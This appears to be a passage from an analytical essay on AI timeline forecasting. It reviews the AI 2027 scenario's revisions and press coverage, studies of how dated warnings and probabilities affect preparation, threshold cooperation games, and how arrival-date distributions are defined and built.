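In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines already extended past 2027 at publication and had since lengthened a bit, to "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, treated the change as an admission of failure. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term and never had been. He complained that the United States had built its national AI policy on the idea that it was, and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having believed it. Marcus was right that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI before 2030, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo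 still put the chance of AGI arriving during Trump's term at 28%.

A larger wave of coverage followed at the turn of the year, after the team released a new computer model of AI progress. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* put the delay at about three years and the new date for superintelligence at 2034. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that the expert had changed his mind and given humanity some extra time. In Hungary, Qubit ran *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), which translates as "AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed".

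In a January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project objected that several papers had implied the team was once confident of 2027, which it never was. The papers had also compared the year the team previously considered most likely with a date from the new model's median inputs. They presented the new date as Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website used Lifland's inputs by default. The team changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

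On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since publication, and Lifland's about three and a half. The "three-year delay" in the newspapers was therefore close to the real change, but the dates printed with it, 2027 and 2034, made the delay look like seven years. The most likely year had barely moved, and Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both men.

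The Independent correctly described 2027 as the most likely year but still made the faulty comparison, because a reader who has only the mode cannot tell where the median was. The team conceded that the comparison was tricky because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

Qubit made the error that matters most for preparation. It reported that, according to Kokotajlo, AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s *at the earliest*, when his forecast gave roughly even odds of this happening sooner. Kokotajlo at the time still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. A Hungarian official who relied on the article would have concluded that AGI could not arrive by then.

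### Was the title misleading?

In the discussion of Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines, one sympathetic reader asked why the team behind the 2027 warning had not chosen 2029 or 2030, given medians of 2028 and 2031. Choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous" to him. He also feared that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the team and miss the point of its warning.

Lifland replied that a scenario can reasonably use the most likely year, as long as that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the forecaster is open about it. He accepted that it might have been reasonable to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. Another participant defended the early date by arguing that someone with a public platform may have a duty to warn of a serious danger that could come much sooner than people expect, even if it will more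 likely come later.

In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland said the title made people focus on timing more than the team had expected. He thought this was good on balance, because many people came to believe that superintelligence could arrive quickly, which was the intended message. But some fixed on the exact year 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median. He had also hoped the attention would lead others to write rival scenarios, and was disappointed that few good ones appeared.

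By Lifland's own test, the choice of year in AI 2027 was defensible, but the team was not open enough about its forecasts. It published its median forecasts but put only the year in the title, so the year became much more widely known. The team could easily have added a subtitle giving the chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

### How the scenario has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 meant that reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 meant that it was moving half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories of prediction, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they trusted that method less.

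In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected the step to take even longer, since growth in computing power and research staff was likely to slow. They raised the estimated pace to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. They also reported that China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, as it does by mid-2026 in the scenario, and that a survey measure of public concern about AI had risen far less than they predicted.

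An overall pace can hide a shortfall in the prediction that matters most. One critic noted that in the February grading, AI's boost to AI research was, by the forecasters' own estimate, only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on that boost to turn steady progress into an explosion.

Nine months later, the same quantity caused alarm. After METR's evaluators reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", the group's post, said they all now expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and it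 called for a pause. Their separate methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Press coverage followed again, with Croxton (2026) reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'*, on the US defence news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", according to experts. Naam disagreed, citing OpenAI's internal data, which showed that the length of real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, thought the move towards earlier dates was correct but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

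Within nineteen months, the scenario caused a sensation, was postponed, and was revived, all before the year in its title had begun. This doesn't show that the November forecast is right, but it does show that the January headlines were a poor reason to stop preparing. The new title has the same problem as the old one. The forecasters give only a 35–65% chance of top-expert-level AI before 2028, so by their own numbers it would be unsurprising if 2027 passed without it. Many people who read only the title would still treat that as a refutation.

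Ord expected something like this before the November update. In his Forethought essay, he predicted that some people would face a backlash in 2027 because so many people had heard of the scenario and so many outlets had reported it as a precise prediction rather than an illustration.

### A window from the head of a laboratory

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given his forecasts as ranges of years. In February 2025, as Ord quotes him, he expected AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". His January forecast, which named 2026 or 2027 as most likely, did not include a latest year.

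If 2027 ends without such a system, the January statement will look wrong and the February one could still prove right. Its window gives a listener an early date to guard against and a late date by which to judge the forecaster. But "possibly" could mean 10% or 45%, and a planner who would act at 20% needs to know which. The late limit also implies great confidence. At the start of 2026, even Kokotajlo put about half of his probability after 2030. If Amodei's limit passes without such a system, the miss will be harder to explain away than if he had named a most likely year.

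Most people will probably remember the early end of the range anyway. Critics are likely to judge the company first on early 2027, the date that Redwood Research examined. A laboratory's forecasts also face the suspicion that they are marketing. An independent group's forecasts should not face that suspicion, but Marcus argued that even *AI 2027* was close to marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, since investors pay more when they believe that AGI is imminent.

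### Dates that have already passed

People remember failed AI predictions for decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects them. Its early entries include Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that he was confident computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

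The collection cannot show how often dated forecasts fail, because it sorts entries into "falsified" and "open" and has no category for those that came true. It also treats probabilistic forecasts as definite ones. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The site lists this as falsified, although a forecast of a little over 50% should fail almost half the time. Publishing a numerical probability will not prevent this, but it lets the forecaster point to the original number.

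Evidence of what people do after a date fails has to come from outside AI. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, used tidal forces to forecast roughly even odds of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault, in the central United States, on or about 3 December 1990. A panel of earth scientists rejected his reasoning that October, but some schools in the region closed and reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid. No earthquake came. Browning's forecast included a probability, as do the figures behind *AI 2027*, but most of the public response to it concerned the date.

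The sociologist John Farley surveyed residents of the region before and after the date and reported the results in *Earthquake Fears, Predictions, and Preparations in Mid-America* (1998). His surveys suggest that the prediction led many households to prepare, and that neither the preparations nor the belief in a real earthquake risk collapsed when the day passed. The surveys cannot isolate the prediction's effect, because a moderate earthquake shook south-eastern Missouri that September and would have frightened people by itself.

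The finding is encouraging, but it applies only partly to superintelligence. The New Madrid fault produced a series of very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, and seismologists who dismissed Browning's prediction still told residents that the danger was real. People could therefore reject the date and still have a reason to prepare. Superintelligence has no such history, so someone who first heard of the risk through *AI 2027* may find it hard to separate the reason for preparing from the date.

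### Deadlines and false alarms

Climate campaigners have faced a similar problem. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require, among other things, cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030. Activists and politicians turned this into the claim that the world had twelve years left. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama et al., 2019) urged the IPCC to challenge that claim publicly. It warned that a fixed deadline could breed cynicism or a sense of defeat as it approached and passed, and could also be used to justify drastic emergency measures.

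They offer an argument rather than a measurement, and one part of it applies less to AI. Climate damage grows with each fraction of a degree, so a deadline implies a sudden threshold that doesn't exist. The arrival of superintelligence could be much more like a threshold, but nobody knows when it would come. The point about cynicism applies equally to climate and AI.

The best measurements of the harm from false alarms come from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other influences on casualties. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The likely explanation is that people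 who have repeatedly sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again.

They also found that false alarms and the length of warning mattered about equally. Issuing warnings more readily saves some lives by catching more tornadoes but loses others by weakening the response, so an early warning is not always the safe choice. However, regions differ in many ways that a statistical adjustment can miss. Residents of a tornado-prone county also live through many warnings, while the public will hear only a few prominent dates for superintelligence. The size of the effect therefore does not transfer to superintelligence forecasts, though the direction probably does.

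*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the same idea in an experiment. Each night, participants decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and they faced a large penalty if unsalted roads froze. They saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt. The experimenters varied how often the advice was a false alarm, and also gave some participants the probability of freezing.

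Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. A very low rate is only possible if the forecast misses some freezes. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants who also saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions overall. A likely reason is that someone told of a 30% chance of ice does not feel deceived when the road stays clear.

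The experiment is the most relevant of these studies to AI forecasts because it compares a recommendation alone with one that includes a probability. But its participants made many decisions and soon saw each result, so they could learn that the probabilities were reliable. A minister who hears "35–65% before 2028" will see only one outcome and will have to trust that the number is reliable.

### What survives a missed date

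A forecaster who misses a date will probably lose some credibility, but the Browning surveys suggest that people can still believe in the danger if they have another reason to. Ord worries about harm to the wider community, and he advises people working on AI risk to avoid statements that would discredit their position if AI comes late. If Marcus described Krishnan's reaction correctly, *AI 2027* lost standing in the White House more than a year before its date could be proved wrong.

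How much preparation survives after the named year passes quietly depends largely on whether it needs people to keep believing the warning. A household that has bolted its water heater to the wall is safer whatever it thinks of the next earthquake prediction. Similarly, a law that requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities stays in force until somebody repeals it, and trained staff keep most of their skills. An emergency unit that needs a new budget each year is much more likely to lose its funding, because its opponents can cite the quiet year that has just ended. If a government acts on a dated warning, it should use the period of high attention for measures that will last even if people stop believing the warning.

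Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans made after the November update. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. A campaign that borrows money, burns out its staff or stakes its reputation on one year fails the second part of that test.

Forecasters can reduce the damage from a missed date by stating in advance what they will conclude if it passes without superintelligence. Someone who gives even odds of arrival before 2028 could publish now the probabilities they would give to 2028 and 2029 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. Releasing the same numbers for the first time in January 2028 would look like making an excuse.

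## Do people and states prepare more when told a date or a probability?

Everyone who came across *AI 2027* saw the same year in its title, so the public reaction can't show whether a probability would have led to more preparation. Testing that requires an experiment that gives similar people different forecasts. Few researchers have run one on AI, and most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, military decisions and laboratory games about climate change. None of it applies directly to superintelligence.

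### How the public reacts to a year

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults about losing their jobs to "transformative AI", meaning AI able to replace workers in a wide range of professions. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, describes the design. Each of three groups read a different year in which experts expected this AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about losing work and policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income.

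UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) includes the journal article's abstract, which reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies. Participants who read any date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they were no more likely to support the policies, and their estimates of when jobs would disappear barely changed.

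When Menon and Zhang looked at the three dates separately, only 2060 raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. They suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. The nearer dates could have raised worry by almost as much and just missed significance, so the result doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, but it counts against the idea that the earliest date is the most alarming.

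The near dates may also have told people little new. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023 the median American already expected superintelligence within five years. Someone who expects it by 2028 has little reason to be surprised by a forecast of 2030. This fits the weak effect of the near dates, but it conflicts with the suggestion that people found them hard to believe, unless many respondents expected superintelligence soon without connecting it to their own jobs. In the same surveys, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, so many Americans backed a drastic policy without being given a date.

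Every participant who received a forecast in Menon and Zhang's experiment received a single year, so the experiment compares one point forecast with another, and with none. It cannot show how people would have reacted to a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. Menon and Zhang also measured attitudes only once, straight after participants read a short text about jobs, and they acknowledge that they did not test how credible people find expert forecasts. Still, the result suggests that an early year may not be enough to make the public demand preparation. It agrees with earlier research they cite, in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily raise support for policies against it.

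### Giving the public a probability

People in immediate physical danger often ignore even a warning that leaves no room for doubt. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders on the US Gulf Coast before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although officials had warned them of "certain death". In some low-lying parts of New York, about two-thirds of residents stayed as Superstorm Sandy approached in 2012. People had many reasons for staying, including some that no forecast could change.

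LeClerc's work is a doctoral dissertation supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn. It turns real weather and climate problems into laboratory tasks, in which people decide whether to pay for protection or risk a larger loss. Non-experts consistently made better decisions when the forecast included an estimate of its uncertainty, though some ways of expressing that uncertainty worked better than others. In a road-salting experiment that Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012, participants also trusted forecasts more, and took protective action more often, when the forecasts had smaller errors. (Their later experiment on false alarms used a similar task.)

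Giving people probabilities can improve their decisions without making them prepare more. A road manager who hears "ice tonight" will probably salt the roads, while one who hears that there is a 5% chance of ice may be right not to, under the cost–loss rule. A forecaster who publishes probabilities to encourage preparation must therefore accept that some people will correctly do less. Planners whose threshold for acting is a few percent, as it would be for many in the case of superintelligence, should do more.

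It is doubtful that people would act on a probability of a few percent. LeClerc reviews research in which people treat a probability near zero as though it were zero. He also describes a bias that affects any choice between a certain loss and a possible one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine an outbreak that was expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble to the certain death of 400. Paying for preparation is also a certain loss, taken to avoid a possible one later, so people may be inclined to gamble on not preparing.

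In several studies, people wanted more protection against a low yearly risk when they saw it restated over a longer period. A 1% chance of a flood each year, for example, comes to about 26% over thirty years. Ord's forecast can be restated in the same way, and a listener who ignores a risk of about 3.5% a year may well take notice of a one-in-five chance within five years.

The method is easy to abuse because a forecaster can raise the probability by lengthening the period. The fairest period to quote is the time the listener's preparations would take. A government considering a five-year programme needs to know the chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, because that is the chance that the programme will finish too late.

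### Percentages in front of officials

National security officials often deliberately avoid putting numbers on probabilities. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan and told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success", without saying how good that prospect was. Defenders of vague language worry that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to gamble on it.

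*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 online respondents. In the first of two experiments, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or plan to aid local forces in a counterinsurgency. Some read the analysts' estimates in words, for example that the hostages were "very likely" to be at the suspected location, while others read them as percentages, in this case an 80% chance. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

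Percentages did not encourage gambling, and among online participants they lowered average support for action by 0.45 points. Among 208 officials who read all three stories, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Another 199 officials read only the hostage story, in a version with middling odds. Percentages lowered their support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The 208 officials had also become more cautious about that version, by 0.92 points. The evidence that percentages make officials less willing to act is therefore good for the hostage story and weak for the other two.

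For AI, the effect of such caution depends on which choice is risky. In these stories the risk lay in acting, and the percentages described how likely the action was to go well. Letting a company release a much more capable system before its safeguards are ready is the same kind of decision, so a percentage might lead officials to hold back, which would give others more time to prepare. But when an adviser proposes an emergency unit for AI accidents, acting is the cautious choice and the percentage describes the threat. If the percentage makes an official more cautious, they might fund the unit at once or ask for another study. Friedman and colleagues did not test a decision of this kind.

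Asking for more information makes sense only if the answer will arrive in time to be useful. Friedman and colleagues note that it is sometimes right to act on incomplete information. An adviser who gives an official a probability should therefore also give the last date on which starting to prepare would still be useful, so that the official knows how long they can wait for more evidence.

The experiment compared probabilities given as percentages with probabilities given in words, and neither group saw a date. An official who hears only "2027" has received no probability, and might treat the year as certain or dismiss it. The results don't show which reaction is more common.

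In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, and the effect was largest among those who were worst at the task. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct this. Until it does, there is a case for giving officials a published distribution instead of asking them to make their own estimates in a meeting.

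### A game about a shared catastrophe

A government can believe a forecast completely and still leave preparation to others. If one country pays for research on controlling superintelligence, every country may benefit, including those that paid nothing. Economists study this problem with games in which a group loses money unless its members together contribute enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, designed a game of this kind and ran it with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany. Ten players, who stand for countries, buy poker chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. The game works as follows:

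1. Each player starts with €31, of which €11 can go on chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
2. Each player proposes a target for the group and pledges a number of chips. Everyone sees the pledges, but nobody has to keep them.
3. The players choose their contributions at the same time. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it.
4. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, every player loses €15.

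Suppose all the players know that the threshold is 150. Each ends with €32.50 if they all buy 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody buys any. A player who buys 14 chips while the others buy 15 saves €1 but loses more than €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. The safe outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Buying no chips is also an equilibrium, because one player cannot reach 150 alone, so the players only have to trust one another to aim for the better equilibrium.

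If the threshold could instead be anything from 140 to 160, with every value equally likely, the group is certain to be safe only if it contributes 160 chips. A player who holds back one of those chips saves €1, loses the €0.05 it would have paid, and adds a one-in-twenty chance of losing €15, which costs €0.75 on average. The player therefore gains €0.20, while each of the other nine loses €0.80. Every player has the same incentive to hold back, so contributions fall below 160. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does better by holding back but all of them end up worse off when everyone does.

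If the range is only 145 to 155, one missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of disaster. That costs the cheat €1.50 on average, more than the chip saves. The general condition for cooperation to hold is

$$Q_{max} - Q_{min} \le \frac{X}{c_B - b} = \frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8$$

*Q*<sub>max</sub> and *Q*<sub>min</sub> are the top and bottom of the range, *X* is the loss to each player, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the price of an expensive chip, and *b* is the amount each chip pays back to its buyer. If the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, players who care only about their own money should stop cooperating.

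The students came close to this prediction. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140–160 version, every group failed. The average threshold was the same in all five versions, so uncertainty about the threshold caused the entire collapse.

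In the successful version, the players were right to rely on a single number because the threshold really was 150. If an adviser had quoted "150" to players whose threshold lay between 140 and 160, a group that trusted the adviser and stopped at 150 would have had about an even chance of disaster. Leaving out the uncertainty might win more cooperation but set the target too low.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter much less. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which players kept cooperating when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know what threshold would trigger it. If the same is true of AI, governments may not need to agree on exactly how much damage an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, as long as they all expect it to be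 severe.

### When nobody knows the odds

In these games the players knew the odds. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) also tested players who didn't. Each player in a group of six had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it could be any multiple of €20 up to €240, with equal odds. For the remaining groups, a student in another room had set the odds without knowing what they were for, and nobody else had seen them.

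Average contributions were €121 with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. All ten groups with a known threshold reached €120, compared with two groups with known odds and none with unknown odds. Missing €120 with known odds was not necessarily a failure, because the group's best total in that condition was about €100. The drop from known to unknown odds is less certain than the drop from a known threshold, because each condition had only ten groups and their results varied a lot.

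The comparison between known and unknown odds is the games' closest match to the choice between publishing a distribution and telling governments that nobody has any idea. Ord prefers the second message for policymakers. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, that message could make joint preparation harder, because each government would be less sure what the others will do. When asked afterwards, 40% of players with unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% of players with known odds and 3% of those with a known threshold.

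Groups that cooperated under uncertainty had usually contributed well from the start. When the odds were unknown, the amount a group gave in the first round strongly predicted what it gave later, while its members' first proposals predicted it poorly. Dannenberg and colleagues think early contributions influenced later giving because they cost money. By the same reasoning, a government that funds an AI safety institute this year does more to persuade other governments than one that signs a declaration about the 2030s.

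### From uncertain effort to an uncertain date

In all these experiments, the players knew exactly when the game would end but not how much effort they needed to make. A forecast of superintelligence addresses uncertainty about timing. The results apply most directly to the question of how much safety research, testing or regulation would be enough. Nobody knows the answer, and even a perfect forecast of the arrival date would not provide it.

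Fernández Domingos and Grujić (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, came closer to the arrival-date problem by making the timing uncertain. Groups again had to collect enough money to avoid a shared loss. Uncertain timing led participants to give early, presumably because they might not get another chance, but it also made contributions more unequal. Very uncertain timing appeared to reduce the number of groups that succeeded, and in the groups that did succeed, members matched one another's contributions closely. Wide uncertainty therefore seems to do some of the same harm here as in the other games, but with the benefit of an earlier start, which the other games lack.

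A small calculation shows why the date could matter to governments. Take the earlier example, in which a catastrophe costs 1,000 and readiness costs 20 a year, and split both costs equally among ten countries. Each pays 2 a year to be ready and stands to lose 100. Suppose each country's preparations remove a tenth of the danger for everyone. Together, the ten should want to be ready once the yearly chance of arrival exceeds 2%. For a single country, waiting a year saves 2 but adds an expected loss of 10, a tenth of its 100, if superintelligence arrives that year. A country that considers only its own losses will therefore wait unless the yearly chance exceeds 20%.

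Kokotajlo's early-2026 figure of about 10% for the following year and Ord's of about 3.5% both lie between 2% and 20%, where the world should prepare but each country has a reason to leave it to the others. Settling their disagreement would therefore not have changed what selfish governments did.

With these costs, a selfish government would want to be ready if it believed a sufficiently near and narrow forecast. If every government knew that AI would arrive within a particular five-year window, with all moments equally likely, the yearly chance would reach the 20% threshold as soon as the window opened. Five years is the dividing line in this example, as 15.8 chips was in the game. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast of a 35–65% chance before 2028 also exceeds 20% a year.

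The calculation changes if the preparations work only when every country takes part, as with a treaty that a single holdout could ruin. One country's delay then exposes all ten to the whole danger, so each should want to be ready if the probability is above 2%, the same threshold as for the group. Free riding is no longer the problem, but each government still has to believe that the others will join. A shared date could help, even if it is only a planning date, because governments would know when to expect one another to be ready.

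The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the large rewards that companies and governments expect from being first to build very capable AI. Those rewards make AI a harder case than these games, in which no player earned extra money by bringing the catastrophe closer.

### Warnings that come halfway through

Forecasts usually improve as an event approaches, and better information might restore cooperation that uncertainty has weakened. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2024), with 240 people in groups of six playing much the same ten-round game as Dannenberg and colleagues used. For most groups, the threshold could initially be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, a surprise warning narrowed the range to $84 to $156 for some groups and $108 to $132 for others.

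| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not help, but the precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half. The rise from 42% to 61% could still be chance, since each condition had only ten groups. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for the middle of the range, although another $2 from each player would have removed the remaining risk. People who plan for the median arrival date of superintelligence make a similar mistake.

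The 42% without any warning is much better than the results for wide ranges in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where players chose only once. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty has a weaker effect when players can watch one another and respond over several rounds, which is closer to how governments behave. They also cite earlier evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, so a vague warning of catastrophe may still be worth giving.

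News about AI can also be bad, such as the November 2026 finding that progress inside Anthropic had sped up. A second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026), tested how groups respond to similar news. It put 750 people in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Some groups spent five rounds contributing towards a threshold they thought was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned that it was really between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They then contributed much more, but only 28% of groups given the first warning and 36% of those given the second reached 150 tokens, compared with 28% of groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start.

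The groups had little room to catch up. Five players could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had given 60 by halfway needed 90 of the remaining 100 to reach 150. An AI programme that learns in its third year that it has one year left instead of five is in a similar position. It can spend faster, but it won't have time for some of the work it postponed.

In the same experiment, groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens succeeded only 64% of the time, so certainty was not enough when the task was demanding. When the task was easier, with an average threshold of 100 tokens, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. Cutting the cost of preparation may therefore increase cooperation as much as making the forecast more precise.

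### Making countries keep their promises

Barrett and Dannenberg do not expect science to solve the problem by locating the threshold, because warning signs may fail to appear, may be false, or may come too late to act on. They argue that if fear of the catastrophe does not deter cheating, the countries need to add a penalty of their own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions to make staying out costly.

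The penalty can be smaller than the catastrophe. In the game with a threshold between 140 and 160, a player gained €0.20 by holding back a chip, so a fine slightly above that for each missing chip would have made cheating unprofitable. With a range of 100–200, the fine would have needed to exceed €0.80. In the ten-country example, a country that waits saves 2 and takes on an expected loss of 1 by Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast or 0.35 by Ord's. A yearly penalty of 1.7 would make preparing worthwhile under either forecast, so governments that disagree about the date could still agree on a penalty.

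Hurlstone and colleagues also recommend asking countries for new commitments whenever an early warning arrives. In their 2026 experiment, players' initial pledges were poor predictors of what they eventually gave, but the pledges they made halfway through were much better ones. An AI agreement could require governments to revise their plans after a major change in the forecasts. Enforcing those plans would be harder than in the laboratory, where every player could see what the others had contributed. Governments would need inspections, or some other way of checking one another's work, before they could penalise a country for falling behind.

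## How is a probability distribution over arrival dates built?

A government that wants to weigh the yearly risk of superintelligence against the cost of being ready needs a probability distribution over arrival dates. To build one, forecasters first have to settle what event they are forecasting, who will decide whether it has happened, and what they are assuming about the rest of the world. They then mostly start from expert surveys or computer models and adjust the results by judgement.

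### Settling the question

The definition of the milestone can affect a forecast more than decades of extra time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as much as that would. The superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

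A later deadline should raise the probability, so the fall from 20.5% to 13% probably comes from the change in definition. Part of it could come from the change in survey, since about 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, while 78 answered the follow-up, which offered no reward for accuracy.

A forecast also depends on who will judge whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and asks its members whether most of them will one day agree that AGI exists. Their answers are partly forecasts of one another's opinions, and such forecasts are easy to misread. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panellists would describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. A panellist who is sure that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 25%, but that doesn't mean they see a 25% chance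 of rapid progress. Critics objected to how the institute had handled this question, and commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising its report.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would prefer. For example, AI counts as an automated coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The definition is clear, but companies are unlikely to announce that they have faced this choice, so outsiders would have to guess whether the milestone had been reached.

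These differences make it hard to compare forecasters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put several of them on one chart by assuming they all meant AI able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that the assumption did not fit some of them well.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. In 2026 Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with 2039 as the median of its forecasters' medians. Sentinel assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow development and that no catastrophe would interrupt it. The AI Futures Project adopted a similar condition in August. Until then, its documentation implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

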